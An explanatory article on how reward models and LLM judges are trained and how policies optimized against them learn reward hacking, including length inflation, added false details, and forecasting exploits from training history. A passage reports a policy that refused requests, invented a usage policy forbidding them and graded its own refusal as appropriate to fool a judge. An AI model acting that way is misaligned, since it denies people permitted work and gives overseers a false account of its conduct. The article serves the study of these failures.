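# Predicting which exploits an evaluator will admit from its training history

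## How reward models and judges are built, and how they are exploited

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to give any response a single score that predicts how good people would find it. Developers of AI assistants need reward models because many of the qualities they want, such as tact in a letter of condolence, can't be checked by a program, and paying people to read every response would cost too much. Instead, people compare a sample of responses, and the reward model learns to imitate their choices and then scores millions more. A judge also evaluates responses, but it is a general language model given written instructions to grade or compare them, usually without any training for that purpose.

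An *evaluator* here is either a reward model or a judge. The *policy* is the model whose outputs it scores, and developers either train the policy to score well or keep its best-scoring outputs. An evaluator only approximates the standard it stands in for, so selecting for high scores tends to shift the policy's outputs towards whatever the evaluator overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking.

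### From language model to reward model

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, released by Skywork AI in 2025, is a typical reward model with an unusually well documented history. Its *base model*, the model it was built from, is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with eight billion parameters. A chat model ends in a layer that turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token, or piece of text. To make a reward model, developers add a layer that turns the internal state into one number instead. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual version, a linear layer on top of the final transformer layer. In the reward models of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the added layer reads the state at the token that ends the response, after the network has processed all of it.

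A reward model's score means nothing until the model is trained on *preference pairs*. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one chosen by an annotator and the other rejected. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public collections and kept 26 million. Human annotators checked a small share under a strict protocol, with access to search engines and other tools. Language models labelled more, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. For most of the data, an intermediate version of the reward model helped decide which pairs needed rechecking. The final model's training history therefore includes judgments from several other evaluators.

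The training rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The probability that a person prefers y⁺ is then

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The larger one response's lead in score over another, the higher the predicted probability that people would choose it. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. The *Bradley–Terry loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the chosen response, averaged over the pairs. Minimizing it raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones, with large changes where the model has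 the order wrong and very small ones where the chosen response already has a wide lead. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the loss doesn't determine their absolute values.

A preference pair doesn't record why the annotator chose one response over the other. If annotators often chose the longer of two answers because it contained more information, a reward model can rank many of those pairs correctly, and so lower its loss, by adding points for length.

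### Two ways of optimizing against a score

The simpler way to use an evaluator is *best-of-n*, which draws n responses from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. Liu and colleagues tested their reward models this way on five sets of difficult questions, and with the 8B model the results kept improving as the number of candidates grew. This is the intended effect, and evaluators often produce it.

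Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. In one common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several responses to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and an update makes the responses that beat the group's average more probable and the others less so. Hundreds of such steps follow one another. The textbook objective also charges the policy for moving away from where it started:

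maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes drift from π₀. Drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses written by π, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response is under π than under π₀. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse to a handful of high-scoring answers.

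This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / λ ) / Z(x).

Each response's new probability is its probability under the starting policy, multiplied by exp(score / λ) and divided by Z(x), the sum that makes the new probabilities add up to one. When two responses are compared, Z(x) cancels, and the new odds of the first against the second are the old odds times exp(score difference / λ). If the evaluator overrates the first response by one point, its odds rise by a factor of 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1, exactly as they would for a deserved point. A response with zero probability under the starting policy still has zero probability afterwards, however high its score. Any forecast of what a policy will end up doing must therefore account for both what the evaluator overrates and what the starting policy is likely to write.

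Best-of-n sampling also drifts from the original model, but unlike reinforcement learning, it has a built-in limit on how far. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives the upper bound on the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

### Judges

A judge needs no extra layer or preference pairs. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) defines the method as prompting an off-the-shelf model without task-specific training, and contrasts it with scalar reward models, which return a score without reasons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual prompts. The judge may grade one response on a scale, such as 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, or pick the better of two responses. It may also grade a response against a reference answer, which helps when the judge might not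 know the facts.

The difference between judges and reward models matters for forecasting an evaluator's errors. A judge's standard comes partly from a prompt that anyone with access can read and edit, and partly from the general training of a large model, most of which had nothing to do with grading. A reward model has no such written standard. What it rewards depends on its base model and on the preference pairs used to train it, which shape it through the loss.

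The line between reward models and judges is not sharp. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish discriminative reward models, which output only a score, from generative ones, which first write a critique. Developers fine-tune generative models too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges on about 164,000 graded examples. Their reward was the average of the grades from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, which provides a finer signal than a whole-number grade. Written grading standards do not prevent exploitation either. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that untrained judges of mathematics answers are easy to exploit once reinforcement learning uses them as the reward.

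### Reward hacking: the case of length

The best-known exploit is also the dullest. Responses get longer without getting better.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two small Qwen3 chat models against the Skywork reward model described above. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, the 4B model's average answer grew from 737 tokens to 1,993, while its length-corrected win rate fell from 40.1% to 33.9%. The 8B model's average answer grew from 778 tokens to 1,670, though its corrected win rate rose from 50.2% to 53.5%. Li and colleagues then repeated the training with one change, reducing the reward more for the longer answers in each group. The 4B model then reached 44.1% with answers averaging 859 tokens, so the extra length was not needed for quality.

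The policy learned more than padding in the first run. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, the 4B model's score rose from 66.6 to 85.8, and the run with the rescaled reward matched that score with answers little more than half as long. Real improvement and exploitation happened together, which is one reason developers can miss the exploitation.

The Skywork reward model also scored well on RM-Bench, which tests whether an evaluator can tell substance from style. It was right on 86.5% of the hard cases, compared with 49.3% for its predecessor on a Llama base of the same size. Even so, a policy trained against the newer model learned to write rambling responses.

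*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from longer responses. The researchers sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and calculated how much the reward rose within a bin, that is, among responses of similar length. For a model that answered open-ended questions, using the WebGPT preference data, this rise made up 2% of the total gain, and nearly all of the rest came from moving into longer bins. The within-bin share was 27% on a set of synthetic dialogue preferences and 53% on technical questions. The researchers also replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the policy trained this way beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. These comparisons were made by simulated annotators, who may favour length themselves.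 But picking the longest of eight samples won only 48%, so the length reward must have changed more than the length of the responses.

Optimizing against an evaluator can make outputs shorter as well as longer. Eisenstein and colleagues found that summarization models wrote too little when the evaluator scored factual consistency and too much when it scored general quality, while assistants tuned for helpfulness adopted formulaic answer formats. The *exploit type* therefore varied with the evaluator's training task. This is encouraging for predicting exploits, although the researchers saw the pattern only after the policies had shown it.

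### How much is lost, and in what way

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the damage systematically. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs, smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels, and policies then optimized against the proxies while the gold model kept the true score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the drift, the gold score followed

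best-of-n: d(α − βd)  reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy, and β governs how soon the decline sets in. For best-of-n the peak lies at d = α/2β. Gao and colleagues settled on that curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it at n = 60,000, where it held. The drift penalty disappointed them. It made training stop sooner along the same curve and did not lead to a better one, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. Some later experiments leave the penalty out or nearly so: Li and colleagues set its weight at 0.001, and the judge experiments of Liu and colleagues did without it. In such runs the length of training does most of the work of limiting drift.

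Gao and colleagues could not determine the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) later proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the drift allowed. A policy can gain only from responses that the comparisons carry information about, and beyond a drift of about log M it has used up that information. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the law well, although for the smallest proxies a plain log M fitted about equally well. Either way, more data brings small returns. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by about 40%.

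These laws describe how much a policy can gain before it starts to lose, but not what the losing responses look like. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, policies trained on judges that graded immediately followed the same pattern as before, with the training judge's score rising and the gold judge's falling. Judges that reasoned in writing before grading produced policies that the gold judge rated very highly. One of these policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note assessing the refusal as appropriate. This strategy also worked on a different judge in the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, where the policy won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A rising gold score is therefore weak evidence that a policy is improving when the gold judge is itself a model with the same weakness.

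Predicting which exploit will appear is a separate task from estimating how much damage it will do, and some evidence suggests it can be done once the judge is finished. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied fourteen kinds of worthless answer to mathematics problems, such as a lone opening brace. Before training, they measured how often the judge accepted each kind and how often the starting policy produced it. In the twelve main runs where exploitation occurred, the product of the two rates correctly predicted the first exploit every time, while the judge's error rate alone did so in six. This is a laboratory result, since the policy was small and the researchers had planted the worthless answers in its fine-tuning data.

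It also requires an existing judge and a policy to sample from. A developer who is still choosing a base model, buying preference data or deciding on a loss function has neither. Which of these failures, from the padded answers to the invented usage policy, could that developer have predicted, and from what information?

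## What a forecast of an evaluator's exploits would have to say

A useful forecast identifies a feature of responses that the evaluator will overrate, precisely enough that a later test could prove the forecast wrong. A prediction only that a policy will find something to exploit is nearly always right, but it doesn't help a developer decide what to change. The forecast must also specify whether it is about the evaluator's scores or the behaviour of a policy trained on them, because a forecast that is right about one is often wrong about the other.

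### What counts as a weakness

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, give a definition that anyone who can query the evaluator can apply. Take a feature A, such as bold type. For each of many prompts, make a *counterfactual pair*, which consists of two versions of one response that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that one has the feature and the other lacks it. The evaluator's liking for A is the average difference in score:

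R(A) = E[ r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A) ].

A trusted reference, which may be a group of people or a stronger model, then compares the same two versions. J(A) is the share of pairs in which the reference prefers the version with A, counting a tie as half. The feature is a *weakness* if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, and neither result is likely to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues applied the definition to the Skywork reward model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reference. One test used questions about events that never happened. Adding specific false details to the answers raised the reward model's score by 2.52 points on average, but the reference preferred the embellished version only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.52-point lead corresponds to a predicted 93% chance that people would choose the embellished answer.

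Wang and colleagues decided against the simpler method of sampling responses from a policy and comparing the average scores of those with and without the feature, because a rare feature would hardly ever turn up. That method would also confuse a feature's effect with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it, since answers with lists may be better organized in other ways too. Counterfactual pairs reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the language model that makes the edits may change something else as well. For this reason, Wang and colleagues used editing models from three different companies.

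The definition is narrower than the everyday idea of overrating. If people slightly prefer lists and the evaluator strongly prefers them, J(A) is above 0.5 and the definition finds no weakness, even though a policy could still raise its score by turning everything into a list. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing how often evaluators and people choose the version with the feature, which captures exaggerated preferences as well as outright disagreement. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) likewise compares judges' preference for length with that of human annotators. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than the annotators did, and Qwen2.5-7B by 1.9 points less.

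Neither measure helps when the reference has the same bias as the evaluator. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that GPT-4 and human raters both preferred longer responses, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4 also preferred emojis and hyperlinks, but the human raters did not. If GPT-4 were the reference, an evaluator's preference for emojis would therefore not show up as a bias. Using human raters instead would reveal that preference, but not one for bold type. It might not reveal a preference for flattery either, since the reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured agreeable responses about as much as people did. The problem is greatest when the same annotators supply both the preference labels and the reference, because whatever they prefer then counts as correct and a forecast can only cover what training added to their preferences.

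Questions with known answers partly avoid this problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models would agree with a mistaken user. They kept only the questions on which a model ranked the right answer first without any suggestion from the user, then added the user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models agreed with the user in between 24% and 63% of cases. The correct figure is zero, whatever annotators like. The tact of a condolence letter can't be checked this way, so a forecast about tact has to name its reference and holds only relative to it.

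### From a weakness to a dominant exploit

A weakness is a property of an evaluator's scores. An exploit of that weakness is *reachable* if the policy produces it often enough during training for optimization to reinforce it. It is *dominant* once it shapes most of what the policy writes. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) sets the threshold at half of the sampled responses, which suits exploits that are either present or absent. For a gradual exploit like length, a better measure is the share of the reward gain it accounts for. Singhal and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain on open-ended questions to length.

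A policy may never exploit an evaluator's preference for triple spaces between words, because it may rarely or never sample them. On prompts asking for political opinions, the Skywork model scored triple-spaced responses 0.41 points higher in one round of testing, while the reference almost always preferred normal spacing. But triple spacing appeared in 0.0% of the responses that Wang and colleagues sampled from ordinary language models. Suppose a starting policy triple-spaces one response in a million. With the drift penalty λ at 0.1, an advantage of 0.41 points multiplies the odds by about 60, which raises the rate to only 60 in a million. A much weaker penalty would in theory allow triple spacing to become dominant, but a policy learns only from responses it samples. At 16 responses per prompt, it would sample one triple-spaced response in about 62,500 prompts. *SAGE* (2026) describes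 the same obstacle in training on problems with checkable answers, where a policy effectively cannot learn lines of reasoning that it rarely samples at the start, even when they would earn a reward.

Overconfidence shows that a policy can also fail to use an exploit within its reach. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models, including the Skywork one, preferred a blunt wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, then trained a small Llama chat model against the Skywork model. With the reward unchanged, the policy's stated confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their starting levels. They also trained with a length penalty, which at its strongest cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.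 Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which adds tokens, and the reward model treats the missing hedges as confidence. The reward model had the same weakness in every run, but the policy exploited it only with a change elsewhere in the training, and even then the shift in confidence was small.

### What the forecaster has to go on

A forecast made from the recipe alone draws on the base model, the preference data, the loss function and the training procedure. The forecaster can count how often the chosen response in a pair is the longer one, or query the base model, but has no scores from the evaluator. This is the hardest position to predict from, but the only one in which a forecast could still change the choice of base model or stop the purchase of a dataset.

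Once the evaluator exists, we can measure R(A), and Wang and colleagues have automated the search for features worth measuring. Predicting from its training history that a finished reward model gives higher scores to flattery therefore adds little, since a batch of counterfactual pairs would show whether it does. The training history can still help us choose what to test. The automated search found candidate weaknesses on only seven of its twenty prompt topics, and Wang and colleagues think it probably missed others.

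Even complete knowledge of an evaluator isn't enough to predict how a policy will exploit it. Lamparth and colleagues prove this for reward models that a developer has corrected for one bias. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy, so any test on a fixed set of responses gives the same result in all four, even if it uses the true quality of each response. After optimization, the correction works cleanly in one case, works with side effects in another, replaces one exploit with another in a third, and overcorrects in the fourth, making the policy worse. Forecasting the dominant exploit therefore requires information about the policy, which the evaluator's training history doesn't contain.

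A developer can also run small pilot trainings and extrapolate from them, as Deng and colleagues did with a simulator fitted to ten runs of a smaller model. However, the forecaster has then already seen exploits happen in the pilot runs. A successful forecast shows that small runs resemble large ones, but not whether anyone could have made the same prediction from the training recipe alone.

### How much detail a forecast needs

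A forecast would have to give an exploit's direction as well as its type, because an evaluator with a length bias may favor either long answers or short ones. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on grade-school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a long-winded correct answer. An unbiased model would pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often at either length. An older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era, did far better when the correct answer was long-winded. Several newer models did worse when it was long-winded, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

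The direction can also change with the prompts. Fein and colleagues count the Skywork reward model among those that overshot on mathematics, yet its scores still rose with length across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2. Li and colleagues found that policies trained against it on general instructions learned to ramble. Wang and colleagues found that the same model strongly preferred lists when a user asked for a how-to guide, but showed no such preference across a broad mix of prompts. The preference for longer responses also varied by language in *PRIMEAPE*. When human annotators called a comparison a tie and the judges did not, the judges picked the longer response 54% of the time in Yoruba and 79% in Spanish.

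The strength of a preference matters because optimization responds to the size of a score difference as well as its sign. Forecasting strength in points is awkward, though, because doubling all of a reward model's scores has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the drift penalty. The same half-point difference can therefore have a strong effect in one training run and a weak one in another. The share of counterfactual pairs in which the evaluator picks the version with the feature is easier to compare across models, but it doesn't distinguish a slight preference from an overwhelming one. A careful forecast would give both the share and the point difference.

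Some exploits are more specific than any list of types. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, that signal scored responses containing either word above other responses to the same problem. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, so a forecaster might well have predicted too much whimsy, but hardly anyone would have predicted goblins. OpenAI had to filter its training data for creature words to deal with the habit.

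The case also shows that a developer who knows where an evaluator errs can't predict from this alone which prompts will elicit the resulting behavior. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Later models then learned from text that earlier models had written, including mentions of goblins.

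### Why "it will like length and lists" earns little credit

A forecast can be accurate but of little use when the outcome is easy to predict. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. It defines *skill* as accuracy relative to a reference forecast that takes no special insight, such as the long-run frequency of the event.

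Many forecasts about reward models, like the one about the Sahara, can be right without using any information about the particular case. All five models in the study by Fein and colleagues favored answers that agreed with mistaken users, and all five preferred blunt wrong answers to hedged ones. Someone who predicted both weaknesses for every reward model, without looking at how any was trained, would have been right all ten times. Predicting that a model will favor length and lists is just as generic, and on the mathematics problems the part about length would have been wrong for several of the newer models. Five models is also a small sample for estimating how common a weakness is, especially since three of them share Skywork's training pipeline.

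The standard way to score forecasts stated as probabilities is the *Brier score*, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Skill is then

skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast) / (Brier score of the reference forecast),

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no improvement on the reference.

In an invented example, a developer lists ten candidate weaknesses for a new reward model, and six turn out to be present. The reference forecast gives each of the ten a probability of 0.6. A second forecaster studies the model's provenance and gives 0.8 to five of the six present weaknesses and one of the four absent ones, and 0.2 to the other four.

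| Outcome and provenance forecast | Number of features | Squared error, 0.6 for everything | Squared error, provenance forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, forecast 0.8 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Present, forecast 0.2 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Absent, forecast 0.8 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Absent, forecast 0.2 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Average over all ten | | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The skill is 1 − 0.16/0.24, or one third, but it may have nothing to do with provenance. Suppose records of earlier reward models show that the six features given 0.8 each turn up in 80% of models, and the other four each in 20%. Anyone with those records could have made the same forecast without knowing anything about the new model, so the skill is zero when those base rates are the reference forecast.

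*Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) illustrates this trap with two imaginary islands, one warm and one cold, where the daily weather is random. Forecasters on each island know only their own island's usual range of temperatures. If their forecasts are pooled and compared with the average for both islands, the forecasters appear skilful, and more so the further apart the climates are. The remedy is to compare each island's forecasts with that island's own average. For evaluators, that means using a separate base rate for each weakness, and preferably for each kind of evaluator, since reward models and judges may differ. Separate base rates also stop a forecaster from gaining credit by padding the list with weaknesses that no evaluator would have.

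How fine to make the divisions is a matter of judgment. If newer reward models tend to penalize long-winded mathematics, then a model's release date is already useful provenance, and it is very easy to obtain. A forecast that uses the preference data should be more accurate than one that uses only the date, since otherwise there was little point in studying the data.

Ten features are also far too few. In the example, the skill would have dropped from 0.33 to 0.15 if one of the five correctly predicted weaknesses had been absent, and risen to 0.55 if the one false alarm had been real. A serious test needs many evaluators, and those that share a base model or a dataset don't count as fully independent cases. It also needs a list of candidate features fixed in advance, with room for forecasters to add their own so that they can get credit for predicting ones the list leaves out, such as goblins.

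### The case for forecasting

The argument that an evaluator's training history can reveal its future exploits rests on four premises:

1. Provenance leaves stable traces in what an evaluator overrates.
2. A forecaster can read those traces before the evaluator exists.
3. The weaknesses that provenance explains are the ones that optimization uses.
4. Chance adds little, both in training the evaluator and in training a policy against it.

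Forecasting the dominant exploit requires all four premises in full. Forecasting only the evaluator's weaknesses doesn't require the premise about optimization, and it requires the premise about chance only for the evaluator's own training.

If training history leaves stable traces, reward models built on the same base model or trained on the same preference data should share more weaknesses than reward models that have neither in common. If they don't, there are no traces to base a forecast on. The similarities also have to survive the changes that developers routinely make. A trace of the base model that disappeared after a normal amount of preference training wouldn't help predict the finished reward model's exploits.

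An evaluator's training history could contain real traces of its exploits that people can recognize only in hindsight. A large preference dataset contains patterns that point towards many possible weaknesses, so once a weakness is found, someone can usually find a pattern to explain it. The fair test is a forecast written down before the evaluator exists and scored against a separate base rate for each feature. If such forecasts did no better than the base rates across a large number of evaluators, the premise that training history predicts exploits would fail, even if the later explanations sounded convincing.

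Of the premises, the one about optimization depends most on facts outside the evaluator. It would fail if policies gained most of their unearned reward through oddities that nobody could connect to the base model, the data or the loss. It would also fail if changing only the starting policy regularly changed which exploit took over, because the policy's history would then matter more than the evaluator's. A developer could then have an accurate list of weaknesses and still guard against the wrong one.

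One can test the role of chance by training several evaluators with the same recipe but different seeds, the random numbers that determine a model's initial weights and the order of its data. If their weaknesses vary about as much as those of evaluators from different recipes, the premise is false. Training data could still have a stable effect on average. A dataset might make a tendency to reward flattery more likely across a hundred reward models while leaving the outcome for any single one close to a coin toss, and a developer usually deploys only one. Policy training needs the same test, with repeated runs against a single fixed evaluator. If chance plays a large part in either stage, an honest forecaster would have to give probabilities near the base rates and so would show almost no skill.

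## What the base model passes on to the reward model

The preference pairs used to turn a base model into a reward model contain a tiny fraction as much text as the base model learned from, so some of the base model's leanings may survive this training. Anyone who has the base model can query it, so a forecaster could look for those leanings before paying for any preference data. The most direct evidence that these leanings survive comes from the scores reward models give to one-word answers.

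### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Six of the models were built on Meta's Llama 3 family, whose vocabulary holds about 128,000 tokens, and four on Google's Gemma 2 family, whose vocabulary holds about 256,000. The tokens include word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code. The method, called *exhaustive token search*, scores every token instead of a sample, so it finds each model's highest-scoring one-token reply. It is impractical for longer replies, because the Llama vocabulary already allows about 16 billion two-token replies.

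One developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE". Near the top it also ranked "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first and "opportunity" and "discovery" slightly lower.

To find out what makes two reward models agree, the researchers compared the token rankings of every pair. They then checked whether pairs with similar rankings tended to share a base model, developer, size or position on RewardBench, the leaderboard from which they had picked the models. In a follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) report that the base model accounts for 27% of the variance.

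That figure is for the base model alone. When all four factors are included in one regression, leaderboard position accounts for nearly all of the effect, and the base model's contribution is only marginally significant (p < 0.10). The best-fitting regression keeps both, with coefficients of 0.69 for leaderboard position and 0.05 for the base model. The two factors are hard to separate in this sample because three of the four Gemma-based models held the top three places among the ten and the fourth came last.

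### Freedom and love

In 2026 Christian and colleagues tested the same ten models again with 54 prompts. Half asked for the greatest thing and half for the worst, with variations such as "the best thing in the world" and "the most terrible thing of all time". The researchers scored words from a dictionary that psychologists compiled to measure two broad concerns in text, rather than looking at whichever words ranked highest. *Agency* covers individual goals, with words like "success", "skills" and "freedom". *Communion* covers relationships, with words like "love", "friends" and "family".

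When the prompt asked for something good, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages measured in units of the spread within the groups, was between 0.40 and 0.43, so the groups overlap a great deal. For two bell curves that far apart, a random draw from the higher one beats a random draw from the lower one a little over 60% of the time. Among their ten top-scoring tokens, Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

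When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, and Llama-based models ranked communion words higher. The reversal matters because a model that simply overrated the word "freedom" would also rank it highly as the worst thing. A second dictionary, which sorts words by moral theme, gave mixed results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. Those differences look more like a preference for certain words than a difference in values. Words about care did reverse, with Gemma-based models ranking them higher as the best thing and lower as the worst.

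### Reading the difference off the base models

If the leaning comes from the base model, the base model's word probabilities should show it. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by the log-probability that the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave each noun as an answer. Llama ranked agency nouns higher for good things and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and both orders reversed for bad things. The pretrained versions, from before any chat training, differed in the same way.

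The researchers also compared the two models across their whole shared vocabulary, without a word list. For this they used the exact solution for an optimized policy, in which each response's probability is multiplied by exp(score / λ). Turned around, the solution gives, for any two language models π₁ and π₂, a reward that would turn the first into the second:

r(x, y) = λ · log( π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x) ) + c(x),

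where c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. One can therefore treat the difference between Gemma and Llama as if it were itself a reward model, and list its highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

The raw ratio gives too much weight to junk. Suppose one model gives a token a probability of one in a trillion and the other one in a billion. The log-ratio is 6.9, ten times that of a word whose probability goes from 20% to 40%, although neither model would ever write the junk token. The *mixture-weighted log-ratio* corrects for this by multiplying by the average of the two probabilities:

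MWLR(y) = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is the token's probability under the first model and q its probability under the second. In the example the common word now scores 0.21 and the junk token a few billionths.

To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared the copy with the original. The ten highest-scoring words were the ten they had trained it to use. Another measure did equally well, but its ranking depended on which model came first. Swapping the models in the mixture-weighted version only reverses the ranking.

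With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens, at 0.50, and "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39. Across all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 chat model with a Llama 3 chat model of up to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored above "Love", and "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens. The gap tended to widen as the models grew. Part of that may only reflect larger models putting more probability on a single answer, since "Love" was the only token to score appreciably below zero in comparisons with the 27B Gemma model.

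The token just below "Love" in the first comparison was a pair of asterisks, which opens bold type in Markdown. This may be more useful than "Love" for forecasting exploits, because a policy can add bold type to any answer. One result from the 2025 study suggests that bold type matters. Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that swaps one token at a time to search for high-scoring replies of two or three tokens on the small Gemma-based reward model that had favoured "LOVE". The best replies it found were "LIFE" and "LOVE" with asterisks attached, which scored above 9, compared with 4.6 for the best single token. Without the same search on a Llama-based model, we cannot tell whether the higher scores for bold type came from Gemma or from the preference data.

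Some of a pretrained model's tendencies don't carry over to the reward model. "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" were among the most likely answers from pretrained Gemma models, but they were missing from the top answers of both the chat versions and the reward models. A forecast based only on the pretrained model would have wrongly predicted that the reward model would favor these answers. The chat version is the better guide, and developers usually start from it.

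### How long the difference lasts in training

Public reward models differ in too many ways to isolate the base model's effect, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both on the same preference pairs, with the same Bradley–Terry loss and settings. The datasets were an earlier Skywork collection of about 77,000 pairs and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. The researchers saved each model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on the saved copies.

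On the Skywork pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed until the fourth, and then stayed the same. It stopped narrowing before the models had seen every pair once, and a second pass over the data didn't close it. Both models' scores changed as the gap narrowed. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

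The gap at the end of training was smaller with more pairs, and their source made little difference. The researchers estimate that mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more, but this estimate applies only to Llama and Gemma. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones, and their distance from the Llama-based ones persisted at 106,000 pairs. On the Skywork pairs, that distance seemed, if anything, to grow during training.

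The researchers also found a striking gap between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team had added a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that preserves the model's ability to generate text, and this term could easily preserve the base model's leanings too. The result therefore doesn't show that 630,000 pairs are too few to close the gap under the ordinary loss.

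The controlled runs used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training all the weights might erase more of the base model's influence. The training curves come from a single prompt. The runs also used fixed seeds, so they don't measure how much two runs of the same recipe would differ by chance.

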